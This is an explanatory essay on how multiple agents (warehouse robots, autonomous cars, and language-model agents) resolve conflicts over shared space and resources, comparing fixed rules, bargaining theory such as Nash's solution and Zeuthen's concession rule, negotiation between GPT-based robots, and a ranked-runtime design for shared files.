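Priorities can instead change as the robots move. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes PIBT, an algorithm that does this and plans only one step at a time. A robot's priority rises by one at every step until it reaches its target, then drops below that of every robot still on its way. This prevents starvation much as the timestamps in wait-die do.

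At each step, the robots choose in order of priority, and each requests the neighbouring cell closest to its target. Suppose a high-priority robot, H, requests the cell where a low-priority robot, L, is standing. L can get out of the way only through a cell that M, a medium-priority robot, would also request. In strict priority order, M would choose before L, and L would stay stuck in front of H. L therefore takes on H's priority for this step and chooses before M, which has to go elsewhere.

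If another robot blocks L, L passes the borrowed priority on to that robot, and a chain forms. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, it answers "invalid", and the robot that made the request tries its next-best cell. If that robot runs out of cells, it answers "invalid" in turn. A robot that has lent its priority moves only after it receives "valid". The robots exchange messages but do not negotiate, because a robot can refuse to move only if it has no free cell, not because it has something better to do.

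Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot reaches its target if each pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells. Suppose another robot occupies the next cell that the top-priority robot is trying to enter on such a loop. The blocking robot inherits the top priority and tries to move to another cell, as does any robot that blocks it in turn. If one of them finds a free cell, the chain can move. If the whole loop is full, the robot in the last cell can move into the cell that the top-priority robot is leaving, so every robot on the loop advances one cell. The top-priority robot can therefore always enter the cell it is trying to reach.

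The top robot therefore reaches its target in at most *d* steps, where *d* is the distance between the two cells that are farthest apart. Its priority then drops and another robot becomes the top one, so each of *n* robots reaches its target at least once within *d* × *n* steps. An open grid of 20 by 20 cells meets the condition, because any two neighbouring cells belong to a small square. For this grid *d* is 38, so 100 robots need at most 3,800 steps, and most would arrive far sooner.

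The corridor with the bay doesn't meet the condition because none of its cells is on a loop. Okumura and colleagues show how PIBT can fail in such places. If one robot is in a dead end and another has that cell as its target, the first has nowhere to go and the second waits next to it forever. PIBT also doesn't guarantee that all robots will be at their targets at the same time, because a robot that has arrived may have to make way for others. This would matter in a car park, but it hardly matters in a warehouse, where a robot that has delivered one package leaves to fetch the next.

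PIBT is very fast. On an ordinary laptop, it planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map with 43,151 cells in at most five seconds, and its solutions averaged less than 1.5 times the optimal cost. Part of this inefficiency comes from looking only one step ahead. *winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) gives the example of two robots that must swap places, where the lower-priority robot takes needless detours. PIBT can even produce livelock. The extended version in that paper plans several steps ahead, which reduces both problems if the designer chooses a suitable number of steps.

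Recent work has tried to bring these methods closer to real machines, whose movements vary in duration. *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) extends PIBT to actions of different lengths. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) deals with robots that must turn on the spot before driving in a new direction. When such a robot is due to leave its cell, it may spend the next step turning, so the cell is still occupied when the other robot is due to enter it. The carousel argument assumes that every robot on the loop can leave at once, so it does not apply to these robots as it stands.

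*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared rule-based methods with strategies that simulated warehouse robots had learned by trial and error. The learned strategies did better in complex, crowded layouts, but the rules remained competitive in simpler or roomier ones because they need less computing. This result is an argument against hand-written rules, but it hardly supports negotiation, since the robots learned how to avoid deadlock in training and did not bargain over each conflict.

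### Booking space at a crossroads

Cars at a crossroads differ from warehouse robots in that they belong to different people, and no central planner chooses their routes. Dresner and Stone leave each car in control of its own driving but require it to book its way across. A program called the intersection manager divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and handles each request as follows:

1. The car sends the time and speed at which it expects to arrive, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
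2. The manager simulates the crossing and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment, with a safety margin.
3. If another car has already booked one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise it books the tiles and sends a confirmation, which includes how the car must accelerate on its way across.
4. A car without a confirmation stays out, slows down and asks again.

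The rule is first come, first served. Lost messages can delay a car but can't cause a crash, because a car that receives no confirmation assumes it has no booking.

Dresner and Stone report that booking can cut delays by two orders of magnitude compared with traffic lights. In simulations with three lanes in each direction, the average delay with booking rose to only about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. Cars from all directions can cross at once, passing closer to each other than human drivers could safely manage.

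In heavy traffic, the first version eventually deadlocked because it required cars to keep a constant speed inside the intersection. A car that had slowed down after a refusal crossed slowly and occupied its tiles for longer, so the next car was more likely to be refused and slow down even more. Cars were booking tiles for such long periods that the computer running the simulation ran out of memory. Dresner and Stone solved this by letting cars accelerate as they cross.

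Another problem arose within a single lane, where cars farther back sometimes booked tiles that the front car needed. The front car then could not get a booking, and the cars behind could not use theirs because it was in the way. Now, when the manager refuses a car, it also refuses requests from cars that appear to be behind it until the refused car has a booking. Rules that seem harmless individually can block traffic when combined, and designers may discover this only by running them.

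*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) points out that first come, first served needs only minimal information. But the intersection manager then has no information about which passengers are in a hurry. Dresner and Stone made an exception for emergency vehicles. While an ambulance is approaching, the manager accepts bookings only from its lane, which also clears the cars in front of it. But a designer has to anticipate each such exception.

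*LIDSA* (2026) criticizes booking systems more generally for not reasoning about intent, priority or context. It replaces first come, first served with a system that assigns the right of way by interpreting the situation. It still uses deterministic execution and fixed rules to check that each decision is safe, so it disagrees with Dresner and Stone about who should go first but still relies on rules to avoid collisions.

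### Taking turns without a manager

The simulated cars in *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) use traffic lights at crossings and resolve other conflicts among themselves by a fixed procedure, without an intersection manager. At each time step, every car selects a preferred action. Cars farther ahead on the same road then decide before those behind them, much as human drivers react mostly to the traffic in front.

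A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any car level with it or behind it whose plans conflict with the move. Every car has a token count, the number of steps since it last made progress. Among the cars in conflict, the one with the highest count wins, and ID numbers break ties. The winner may change lanes if the move is safe, and a car that received a request and lost has to brake. A car's count returns to zero once it moves forward, so any car that keeps waiting eventually wins.

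The proof that cars never collide requires every car to start with a safe backup plan, meaning that it can brake to a stop without hitting anything. After that, no car may collide with another or make a move that would leave any car without a safe plan. If all cars have a safe plan at one step, they therefore have one at every later step. In the simulations, cars travel at up to three cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step. A car at full speed covers 2 + 1 = 3 more cells before it stops, so it needs at least three empty cells between itself and a stationary car ahead.

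The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every car follows the procedure, and all cars have the same physical abilities.
- Cars know the intentions and token counts of the cars around them, without communication errors.
- Every crossing has traffic lights, which never send cars into each other's path and stay red long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.
- Roads have at most two lanes in each direction and no obstacles on them.

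Cars could satisfy the safety guarantee by never moving, so Cai and colleagues also prove that every car reaches its destination. This proof requires very light traffic. The whole network must have fewer than *M* − 1 cars, where *M* is the number of cells in the smallest loop of road, not counting crossings. This limit prevents cars from filling a loop in which each waits for the one ahead. If the smallest loop has 40 cells, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars, however large the city is.

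Cai and colleagues call this limit conservative, and their simulations support this. They ran 100 trials on each of three maps with more cars than the limit allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 steps, between 36% and 77% of the cars had arrived, depending on the map. New cars could appear at every step, so many of the rest may still have been on their way. The results suggest that the procedure also works in denser traffic, but the guarantee still covers only traffic within the limit.

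### Agents that ignore the rules

A database runtime can block a write, but an intersection manager can only withhold permission and can't stop a car that enters anyway. Gouru, Lakkoju and Chandra (2024) argue in *LIVENET* that right-hand rules, bookings and auctions all depend on cooperative behaviour the designer specified in advance, and that they often fail when other agents are unpredictable and might not cooperate. They add that the rules disturb robots more than necessary, for example by making them circle each other when one could have slowed down a little.

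Their alternative is a neural network that controls each robot separately. The robot observes the others through its sensors, without exchanging messages, and changes its speed just enough to let another pass. In simulated doorways and corridors, general navigation methods failed to reach the goal. Methods designed for tight spaces succeeded, but they were 10 to 20 times slower and disturbed the robots' paths four to five times as much. Such comparisons need some care, because Chandra and colleagues warn that papers in this field make different assumptions about communication and cooperation, and sometimes do not state them.

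The same objection applies to negotiation, because an agreement about who goes first also fails if one side breaks it. Gouru and colleagues' own controller still contains a fixed constraint on how close the robot may come to others. A robot can apply this constraint alone, whatever the others have agreed to, which it cannot do with a right-hand rule.

Dresner and Stone accept part of the criticism. They promise safety only for vehicles that follow the protocol, and argue that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a suicidal driver can steer into oncoming traffic under any system. They also expect cars to act in their own interest, and try to rely on information that cars have no reason to falsify. For example, a car might lie about its position in the lane, so the manager estimates it from the arrival time and speed in the car's request, which must be correct for the booking to be useful.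 They suggest cryptographic keys for emergency vehicles, where the temptation to cheat is obvious. The token scheme of Cai and colleagues has no such protection, so a car that overstated its count could win every conflict.

People who drive themselves can't send requests, so they would wait at the crossing forever if the manager accepted only bookings. Dresner and Stone therefore add ordinary traffic lights. The manager assumes that any lane with a green light may contain human drivers, and it keeps every tile that cars from that lane might use free of other bookings. Automated cars can still cross on red if they find a path through the remaining tiles. Keeping tiles free wastes space when no human driver is there, but it means human drivers can cross safely just by obeying the lights. In the simulations, average delays fell as the share of human drivers fell.

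The original system also assumed that every intersection has a manager and that no car suffers a catastrophic breakdown. In *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone relax each assumption in turn. They find that cars can coordinate without a manager and keep many of the benefits when traffic is light to moderate.

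## The case for negotiation

A first-come, first-served rule gives the test machine to whichever agent asks first, even if that agent could wait all day and the next one has a deadline in ten minutes. The designer of the rule can't know about the deadline, but the agents can. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives the example of two cars approaching an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there is worth to the other. An agent's alternatives are just as private. Agent B may be the only one that knows whether it could run its tests overnight or on a slower machine.

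Agents that know their own situations can also make trades that a rule would miss. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. A rule that each keeps his own property would prevent any quarrel, but it would also prevent a trade that benefits both. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him for things worth 20, and Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9. One coding agent might likewise give another an early slot on the test machine in exchange for a larger share of the computing budget.

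Some trades need more than two agents. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second choice of three items. Each agent likes its left-hand neighbour's item best and its right-hand neighbour's item least. In any two-agent swap, one agent would get its favourite and the other would get its last choice, so the second agent would refuse. If all three pass their items to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

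Rules also run into cases nobody foresaw. Dresner and Stone had to add an exception for ambulances to their intersection rule. If they added another for fire engines, they would also have to decide which of the two goes first, and that depends on whether the fire engine is on its way to a fire or back to the station.

Finally, there may be nobody who can impose a rule. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, point out that an organisation that builds all the agents in a system can make them follow whatever rule is best for the system as a whole. Nobody can do this when computers owned by the telephone companies AT&T and MCI share out message traffic, because each company wants its computer to serve its own interests. Other researchers had proposed "social laws", rules of conduct that keep agents out of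 conflicts. These assume a designer with full control. When agents have different owners, one may gain by breaking a law that all the others obey.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore look for arrangements that every owner would accept. They imagine representatives of the companies that own the agents meeting to choose a protocol, which sets the deals agents can make and the order in which they make offers. The companies still have to agree on this fixed protocol, but it only governs how their agents bargain and doesn't determine who wins.

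### Dividing ten machine hours

Bargaining theory tries to work out what two self-interested agents would agree on. Suppose A and B can share ten hours on the test machine if they agree on a split. Otherwise, A can use an old machine that does two hours' worth of work, and B gets nothing. The default outcome is therefore worth 2 to A and 0 to B. If A gets *x* hours under the agreement, it gains *x* − 2 over the default, and B gains 10 − *x*. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two gains:

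(*x* − 2)(10 − *x*).

The product is 3 × 5 = 15 at five hours, 4 × 4 = 16 at six and 5 × 3 = 15 at seven. Setting the derivative, 12 − 2*x*, to zero confirms that the maximum is at *x* = 6. A gets six hours and B gets four, so each gains four hours over the default. Because A has the old machine to fall back on, it gets one hour more than it would from an equal split, although it never uses that machine.

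Nash derived the product from a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. The agents should not settle on a bargain if another is better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The units each agent uses to measure its gains should not matter.

We can show that these conditions lead to the product by choosing units in which the bargain with the largest product gives each agent a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, the agents could agree on a lottery between it and the first bargain that had a product above 1. We can then add imaginary bargains to make the set of options symmetric while keeping every total at or below 2. From this larger set, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 each. Under the third condition, the agents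 should still choose that bargain when the imaginary ones are removed.

The condition about units is awkward for anyone who favours negotiation on the grounds that it takes account of need. If every hour becomes twice as valuable to A, A's gain becomes 2(*x* − 2). This doubles the product for every split, so the best split is still six hours for A and four for B. The split does change if A runs out of uses for the machine. If A's job needs only five hours, A gets five and B gets the other five.

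Nash also assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Negotiation was supposed to be necessary because agents have private preferences, which the last assumption rules out. In practice, agents have to rely on what they tell each other, and they may have reasons to lie.

### Offers and counter-offers

Nash described the result of bargaining but not the steps that lead to it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of offers. One agent proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. There is no deadline, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

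Suppose both agents have the same δ, and neither has an old machine to fall back on. Write *s* for the share that the proposer can secure. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and can secure *s* then, which is worth δ*s* now. The proposer therefore has to offer δ*s* and can keep the rest:

*s* = 1 − δ*s*, so *s* = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder accepts at once because it would gain nothing by waiting. The agent that makes the first offer gets about 5.3 of the ten hours if δ is 0.9 and about 6.7 if δ is 0.5. As δ approaches 1, the agents lose almost nothing by waiting, and the split approaches five hours each.

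Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky later replaced impatience with a risk that the talks break down after each refusal. In the example with A's old machine, a 10% risk gives A 6.2 hours if it makes the first offer and 5.8 if B does. As the risk shrinks, both figures approach the six hours of Nash's solution.

When the agents are not equally patient, the one in a hurry does badly. Suppose A's δ is 0.9, while B is close to a deadline and has a δ of 0.5. By the same reasoning, B gets only 0.9 hours of the ten if A makes the first offer, and 1.8 if B does. B's position is weaker because the delay after a refusal hurts B more than A. B may still get the machine first if it has something else to trade for the earlier turn.

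Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a similar effect when agents share work. In one of their examples, a joint job has a light part that takes 2 units of work and a heavy part that takes 6. One agent is willing to do at most 3 units to reach its goal, and the other at most 6. Together they would do up to 9 units and the job takes 8, which leaves a gain of 1, and the product rule gives each agent half. A lottery achieves this split by giving the first agent the light part seven times out of eight, so that it expects to do 2.5 units and the other expects to do 5.5. The agent that cares more about its goal does more than twice as much of the work, so it has a reason to pretend to care less.

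### Making concessions in rounds

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also turned haggling into a procedure that a program can follow, the monotonic concession protocol. As Endriss describes it, both agents make proposals simultaneously in each round. After the first round, an agent can either repeat its last proposal or concede, which means proposing something strictly better for the other agent. They reach an agreement as soon as one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end with the default outcome.

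The protocol does not determine who should concede. A rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930 answers this by comparing how willing each agent is to risk conflict, meaning a breakdown of the talks. This willingness is the loss from accepting the other's proposal, divided by the loss from a breakdown. With all gains measured from the default outcome, the formula is:

*Z* = (gain from own proposal − gain from other's proposal) / gain from own proposal.

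If an agent's *Z* is close to 1, accepting the other's proposal is hardly better for it than a breakdown, so it has little to lose by holding out. The agent with the lower *Z* must concede enough that the other will have to concede next. If the values are equal, both concede.

Suppose A and B divide the ten hours in whole hours, and A still has the old machine worth two. A starts by asking for nine hours, and B starts by offering A five:

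| Round | A asks for | B offers A | A's *Z* | B's *Z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | (7 − 3)/7 = 0.57 | (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80 | A concedes |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40 | (5 − 3)/5 = 0.40 | both concede |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | agreement |

The economist John Harsanyi interpreted these numbers as the highest chance of refusal each agent can accept before conceding becomes the better choice. In the first round, A can take a sure gain of 3 or hold out for 7, so holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that B refuses is below 57%. B can accept a chance of up to 80%, so A concedes first. If A asked for eight hours, its limit would be 50% and B's would be 60%, and A would have to concede again. A therefore asks for seven hours.

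Rearranging the formula shows that the agent with the lower *Z* always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains, which makes it the worse proposal by Nash's standard. That agent has to improve its proposal. In the first round, A's proposal has a product of 7 × 1 = 7 and B's has 3 × 5 = 15, so A has to improve. The agents reach Nash's solution when no better proposal is left.

The protocol must end because there are finitely many possible deals and an agent can never return to a proposal it has given up. In every round, either an agent concedes or the talks end. In the example, A can ask for at most ten hours, and B has no reason to offer fewer than two, since A would rather use its old machine than accept less. The gap therefore starts at eight hours at most and shrinks by at least one hour whenever an agent concedes, so the talks end by the ninth round, whatever strategies the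 agents follow.

Endriss points out that this proof covers the protocol but not the agents. An agent whose reasoning never finishes can hold up a round forever, unless its silence counts as a refusal after a deadline. With three or more agents, the proof also depends on what counts as a concession. If A only has to improve its offer to one of the others, it can alternate endlessly between favouring B and favouring C. Endriss shows that six other definitions rule this out, including one that requires the new proposal to be better for at least one other agent and worse for none of them.

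Zeuthen's rule has a weakness at the last step. Suppose A's old machine is worth three hours instead of two, and at the last step A asks for seven hours and B offers six. Each would gain 4 from its own proposal and 3 from the other's, so under the rule both should concede. But if A expects B to concede, it does better by insisting on seven, and B has the same reason to insist on six. If both insist, they get only the default, as in the test-machine game. According to Endriss, agents can deal with this by randomising at the last step, but they then lose some of the benefit of agreement. With these numbers, each agent would insist with probability 1/7, and the talks would fail about 2% of the time.

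A simpler protocol avoids this problem. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the larger product of gains takes effect, with a coin toss to settle ties. No agent can gain by proposing anything other than its favourite among the deals with the largest product. In the original ten-hour example, both agents would immediately propose six hours. Agents that know each other's gains therefore don't need to haggle. Endriss studies concessions anyway because they resemble the way people negotiate.

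### When only one agent can get what it wants

Agents can negotiate even when their goals exclude each other and there is no resource, such as time, to divide. In an example by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, one agent wants a white block on top of a black one, and the other wants the black block on top of the white one. No arrangement satisfies both or offers a compromise, but the agents can agree to toss a weighted coin to decide whose goal is met, and they negotiate over the weighting. If they can't agree on it, the blocks stay where they are.

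Say A wins with probability *p*, and write *G* for each agent's gain from winning. The product of their expected gains is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *G*(A) × *G*(B).

This product is largest when *p* is one half, whatever the two gains are. Under the product rule, the agents therefore settle on a fair coin unless the blocks already stand the way one agent wants them. In that case, that agent lets the talks fail because a coin toss could only make it worse off.

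Zlotkin and Rosenschein concede that tossing a coin is fair but inefficient. Suppose winning is worth 90 to A and 10 to B. With a fair coin, A expects 45 and B expects 5, a total of 50. If A went ahead without a toss, the total would be 90. In this case, a fixed rule that happened to rank A first would do better overall than negotiation, even though negotiation was supposed to be the method that takes account of urgency.

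Payments would solve the problem. If A could go ahead and pay B, the product rule would divide the 90 equally. A would do as well as it does with the coin, and B would get 45 instead of 5. The model leaves out payments and promises of future favours, but a designer can give agents something to pay with, such as the credits in *SCARCE*.

Agents that cannot both achieve their goals can still cooperate on the parts they share. In another example, two agents want the same block in different places, but both also want to swap two other blocks. Each values its whole goal at 12 units of work and would need 10 to achieve it alone. If they toss a coin at the start and the winner works alone, each expects a gain of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they instead do the swap together and then toss the coin, each does 2 units of work on the swap. The winner does another 2 and gains 8 overall, while the loser loses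 2, so each expects a gain of 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give this figure as 4, which omits the loser's wasted work, but their own general formula gives 3.

Deals like this can also lead agents to leave work undone that they could have finished. In one case, the agents could achieve both goals and expect a gain of 2 each, but they would expect 4 each by doing only the shared part and then tossing a coin to decide whose goal to complete. This happens only when the goals are barely worth the effort, but a principal who needs the job done might still object.

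The loser of the toss also has to accept the result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments and that someone can monitor and, if necessary, enforce them. This assumption weakens the argument that negotiation suits agents with no common authority, because such agents may have nobody to enforce the deal.

### Robots that talk at a doorway

The protocols described so far need a definite set of deals and a number for what each deal is worth to each agent. Language-model agents can do without both by describing their tasks to each other in ordinary words. Mahadevan, Zhang and Chandra (2025), in *GAMECHAT*, tested this with simulated robots that take passengers to different places. Each robot uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and knows its own errand but not the other's. When two robots approach the same narrow space, they go through these steps:

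1. As soon as they can see each other, they take turns sending messages about their errands, and keep driving while they talk.
2. They stop when they agree on whose errand is more urgent, or when each has sent four messages.
3. The robot with the more urgent errand becomes the leader and drives at full speed. The other slows down just enough to arrive as the leader leaves.
4. If a collision is imminent and they have not agreed, they follow a set strategy, under which the robot that would reach the crossing point sooner goes first. They may change roles if they reach an agreement after that.

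The robots are 20 centimetres wide and move at up to 0.3 metres per second. They had to pass through a doorway 40 centimetres wide or cross a small intersection. Mahadevan and colleagues ran 18 versions of each scenario, varying the errands and sometimes moving one robot 25 centimetres farther back. A trip to the hospital counted as the most urgent, followed by the airport and then the grocery store.

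They compared the talking robots with two existing controllers that do not communicate, and with GameChat's own set strategy used alone. One of the controllers can avoid collisions but has no way to resolve a deadlock. It got stuck in all 18 doorway runs and in 6 of the 18 at the intersection. No other method got stuck, and no method caused a collision. The table leaves out the controller that got stuck, and its times are averages in seconds:

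| | More urgent robot goes first | Its arrival, doorway | Its arrival, intersection | Last arrival, doorway | Last arrival, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing controller that avoids deadlock** | 50% | 11.3 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| **Set strategy alone** | 50% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| **Robots that agree before they meet** | 100% | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

The robots that talked got the order right every time, while the others did no better than chance. The last robot was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later with talking than with the set strategy, which seems a small delay. The conversations took 2.8 seconds on average, and a robot at full speed covers about 80 centimetres in that time. In the same time, one of Dresner and Stone's cars at top speed would get more than halfway to the intersection.

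The comparison between 100% and 50% is weaker evidence for negotiation than it seems, because the methods that scored 50% had no information about the errands and could only get the order right by luck. Mahadevan and colleagues also tested robots that knew each other's true priorities from the start, and they did exactly as well as the robots that agreed before they met. A fixed rule that ranked hospital, airport and grocery trips would therefore have done just as well, provided each robot honestly announced its errand.

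Negotiation is more useful when no fixed priority list covers the case. In one comparison by Mahadevan and colleagues, a fire engine on its way to a burning apartment met an ambulance taking someone to the emergency room, and the language models gave priority to the fire engine. The paper reports only four such comparisons, too few to show how reliable these judgements are. In early trials, the models sometimes forgot their errands, made up instructions or lost track of what they had agreed, and the researchers had to rewrite the prompts. Negotiating in ordinary language also lets robots from different manufacturers communicate without a shared message format, and it lets people take part.

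For more than two robots, the method changes to something closer to a vote under a fixed rule than to a negotiation. Each robot announces its errand and then broadcasts a ranking of all the errands, and the system combines the rankings by comparing the robots two at a time. Groups of three, four and five robots always got the order right at the doorway.

### What the equilibrium proof covers

Mahadevan and colleagues present GameChat as suitable for self-interested robots and prove that neither robot has an incentive to deviate from the strategy. However, the proof applies only to the set strategy, in which the robots don't talk. The robot that would arrive sooner goes first at full speed, so it can't do any better. The other is already going as fast as it can without causing a collision. It might threaten to drive on regardless, but the threat is not credible, because a collision would be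 worse for it than waiting. Neither robot can gain by lying, because the strategy uses only positions and speeds, which both can observe.

The proof does not cover a robot that says it is going to the hospital when it is really going to the grocery store. Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' honesty and helpfulness make the system vulnerable to false claims of priority, and they leave this problem to future work.

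Even honest agreements fall outside the proof. In some runs, the robot with the less urgent errand started closer to the doorway and still let the other go first. By the proof's reasoning, a self-interested robot would do better to break the agreement and drive on, because the other would have to slow down to avoid a collision. Mahadevan and colleagues argue that courtesy is realistic, citing experiments in which people made small sacrifices for others nearby. That may be true of many people, but a company that programs robots to finish their errands quickly might not make them courteous.

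There is also no proof that GameChat's conversations end in agreement. The proof for the monotonic concession protocol depends on a finite set of deals and a ban on withdrawing concessions, and free conversation has neither. An agent can withdraw a concession, reword an old argument or raise a new issue, so the agents need not get closer to a deal with each message. The robots in GameChat always agreed, but they were copies of one cooperative model with carefully tuned prompts. Their conversations are sure to end only because each robot can send at most four messages. If they still disagree after that, the set strategy decides who goes first.

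## The case for negotiation within a fixed rule

Supporters of the third position would handle conflicts between agents roughly as GameChat does. The designer fixes an order of precedence, a time limit and a default outcome, and leaves the rest to the agents' judgement.

The time limit ensures that talks end, and the default ensures that one of the agents gets the test machine even if the talks fail. A default is also easier to design than a pure fixed rule. While a priority list has to be right in every case, including when a fire engine meets an ambulance, a default only has to be tolerable, because the agents can replace it whenever they find something that suits them both better.

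### How the default shapes the deal

Divorce law works much like this. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) reports that probably fewer than 10% of American divorces involved a dispute that went to court. The other couples reached their own agreements, and judges usually approved them with little scrutiny. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. Mnookin and Kornhauser think the law should give couples this freedom, partly because parents know more about their child than a judge does.

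The law influences the deals that divorcing couples make out of court. Suppose it always gave custody to the mother and let the father have the children two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept less than a court would order, so a father who wanted more time would have to offer something, such as money, in exchange. Mnookin and Kornhauser call what each side would get in court its bargaining endowment.

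The test machine can show how much this matters. Suppose agents A and B can pay each other in credits. Going first instead of second is worth 6 credits to B, which has a deadline, and 2 credits to A. If neither agent gets the machine tonight, B is 9 credits worse off than if it had gone second, and A is 1 credit worse off. Whatever the default, the best deal is for B to go first, which is worth 6 credits in total. If the agents gain equally from making a deal, as in Nash's solution with payments, the default determines how much B pays:

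| Default outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | B pays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes first** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Coin toss** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **B goes first** | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Neither gets the machine** | −1 | −9 | 7 |

B pays the most under the last default, even though that default looks neutral because it treats both agents alike. B even pays more than the first turn is worth, because it would lose far more if the talks failed. If the agents had no credits or anything else to trade, a self-interested A would insist on going first whenever that was the default.

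A coin toss also favors the party that minds risk less. Mnookin and Kornhauser discuss a proposal that equally suitable parents draw straws for custody. Each parent could expect half the child's time on average, but one who dreaded losing everything would accept less than half to avoid the draw. Likewise, B would pay more than 2 credits to avoid a toss if its principal disliked gambling.

A new default can shift bargaining power even between people who never use it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law: Divorce Laws and Family Distress* examines reforms, introduced by American states at different times, that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. It argues that the reforms gave abused spouses more bargaining power, which could stop the abuse even in marriages that continued.

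The strength of such effects is less clear. Mnookin and Kornhauser concede that no theory of bargaining can confidently predict how a given legal rule will change the deals people make. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, based on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, treats the law's influence on private negotiations as an open question and suggests that this influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information. Agents, too, can bargain from a default only if they know what it is.

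### How to set the time limit

The form of the time limit affects how often the default takes effect. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an OpenAI model from 2025, negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Each message used up as much time as a person would need to say it aloud. When the agents learned the total time only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they also saw the remaining time at every turn, they reached 97 deals. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they agreed at least 98% of the time.

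The default might therefore decide 96% of conflicts when the designer expected the agents to settle most of them themselves. The results varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 reached a deal in 45% of negotiations without the countdown and 72% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached one in either case. A limit on turns seems safer, as long as each turn also has a time limit.

### A fixed order with room for judgement

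Lyu and colleagues apply the third position to shared files and live systems. In their system, CoAgent, the runtime fixes the agents' order, and each agent decides what a conflict means for its own plan. The agents don't bargain with each other. Locks and optimistic concurrency control make an agent wait or start again after any overlap, because an ordinary database program can't tell whether a change matters. A language model often can, so an agent that has read a log can carry on if another agent adds a line to it. If one value in an agent's plan is out of date, the agent can correct that value and keep the rest.

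CoAgent works as follows:

1. At launch, the runtime gives every agent a rank. The final result should be the same as if the agents had run one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, the runtime includes changes by earlier-ranked agents and leaves out changes by later-ranked ones.
3. Writes take effect immediately, not in a private copy.
4. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the runtime sends the later one a notification with the new value. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs whatever depended on the old value.
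5. If writes to the same object happen in the wrong order, the runtime undoes the later-ranked agent's write, applies the earlier-ranked agent's write and then redoes the first. It doesn't need the agents' judgement for this.

An agent that has finished may have to resume work if a notification arrives. The run ends when all agents have finished and no notifications are outstanding.

Suppose that, of the two agents that share `utils.py`, A ranks before B. B searches the code for calls to `f_A`, finds none and renames the function to `func_A`. A then reads `utils.py`. The runtime gives A the old version, because B's change comes later in the order, and A writes a `main.py` that calls `f_A`. B's search covered that file, so the runtime notifies B, and B changes the call to `func_A`. The result is the same as if A had finished before B started.

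The runtime can easily show an agent an earlier state of a file by keeping old copies. It can record the list of running programs after every change, since it can't copy a past list later. When a database query has to run on live data, the runtime temporarily undoes the later-ranked agents' writes.

All this undoing relies on inverses, actions that reverse a write. Each tool that changes something has one part that saves whatever is needed to restore the old state, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy. Each tool also declares which objects it reads and writes, so the runtime can detect overlaps.

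### Why notifications go only one way

Without a fixed order, notifications could keep agents busy forever. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Suppose both values start at 8 and each agent receives a notification whenever the other changes a value. Both write 4. Each then learns that the value it used has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. The agents are in livelock, although either could have finished if they had taken turns.

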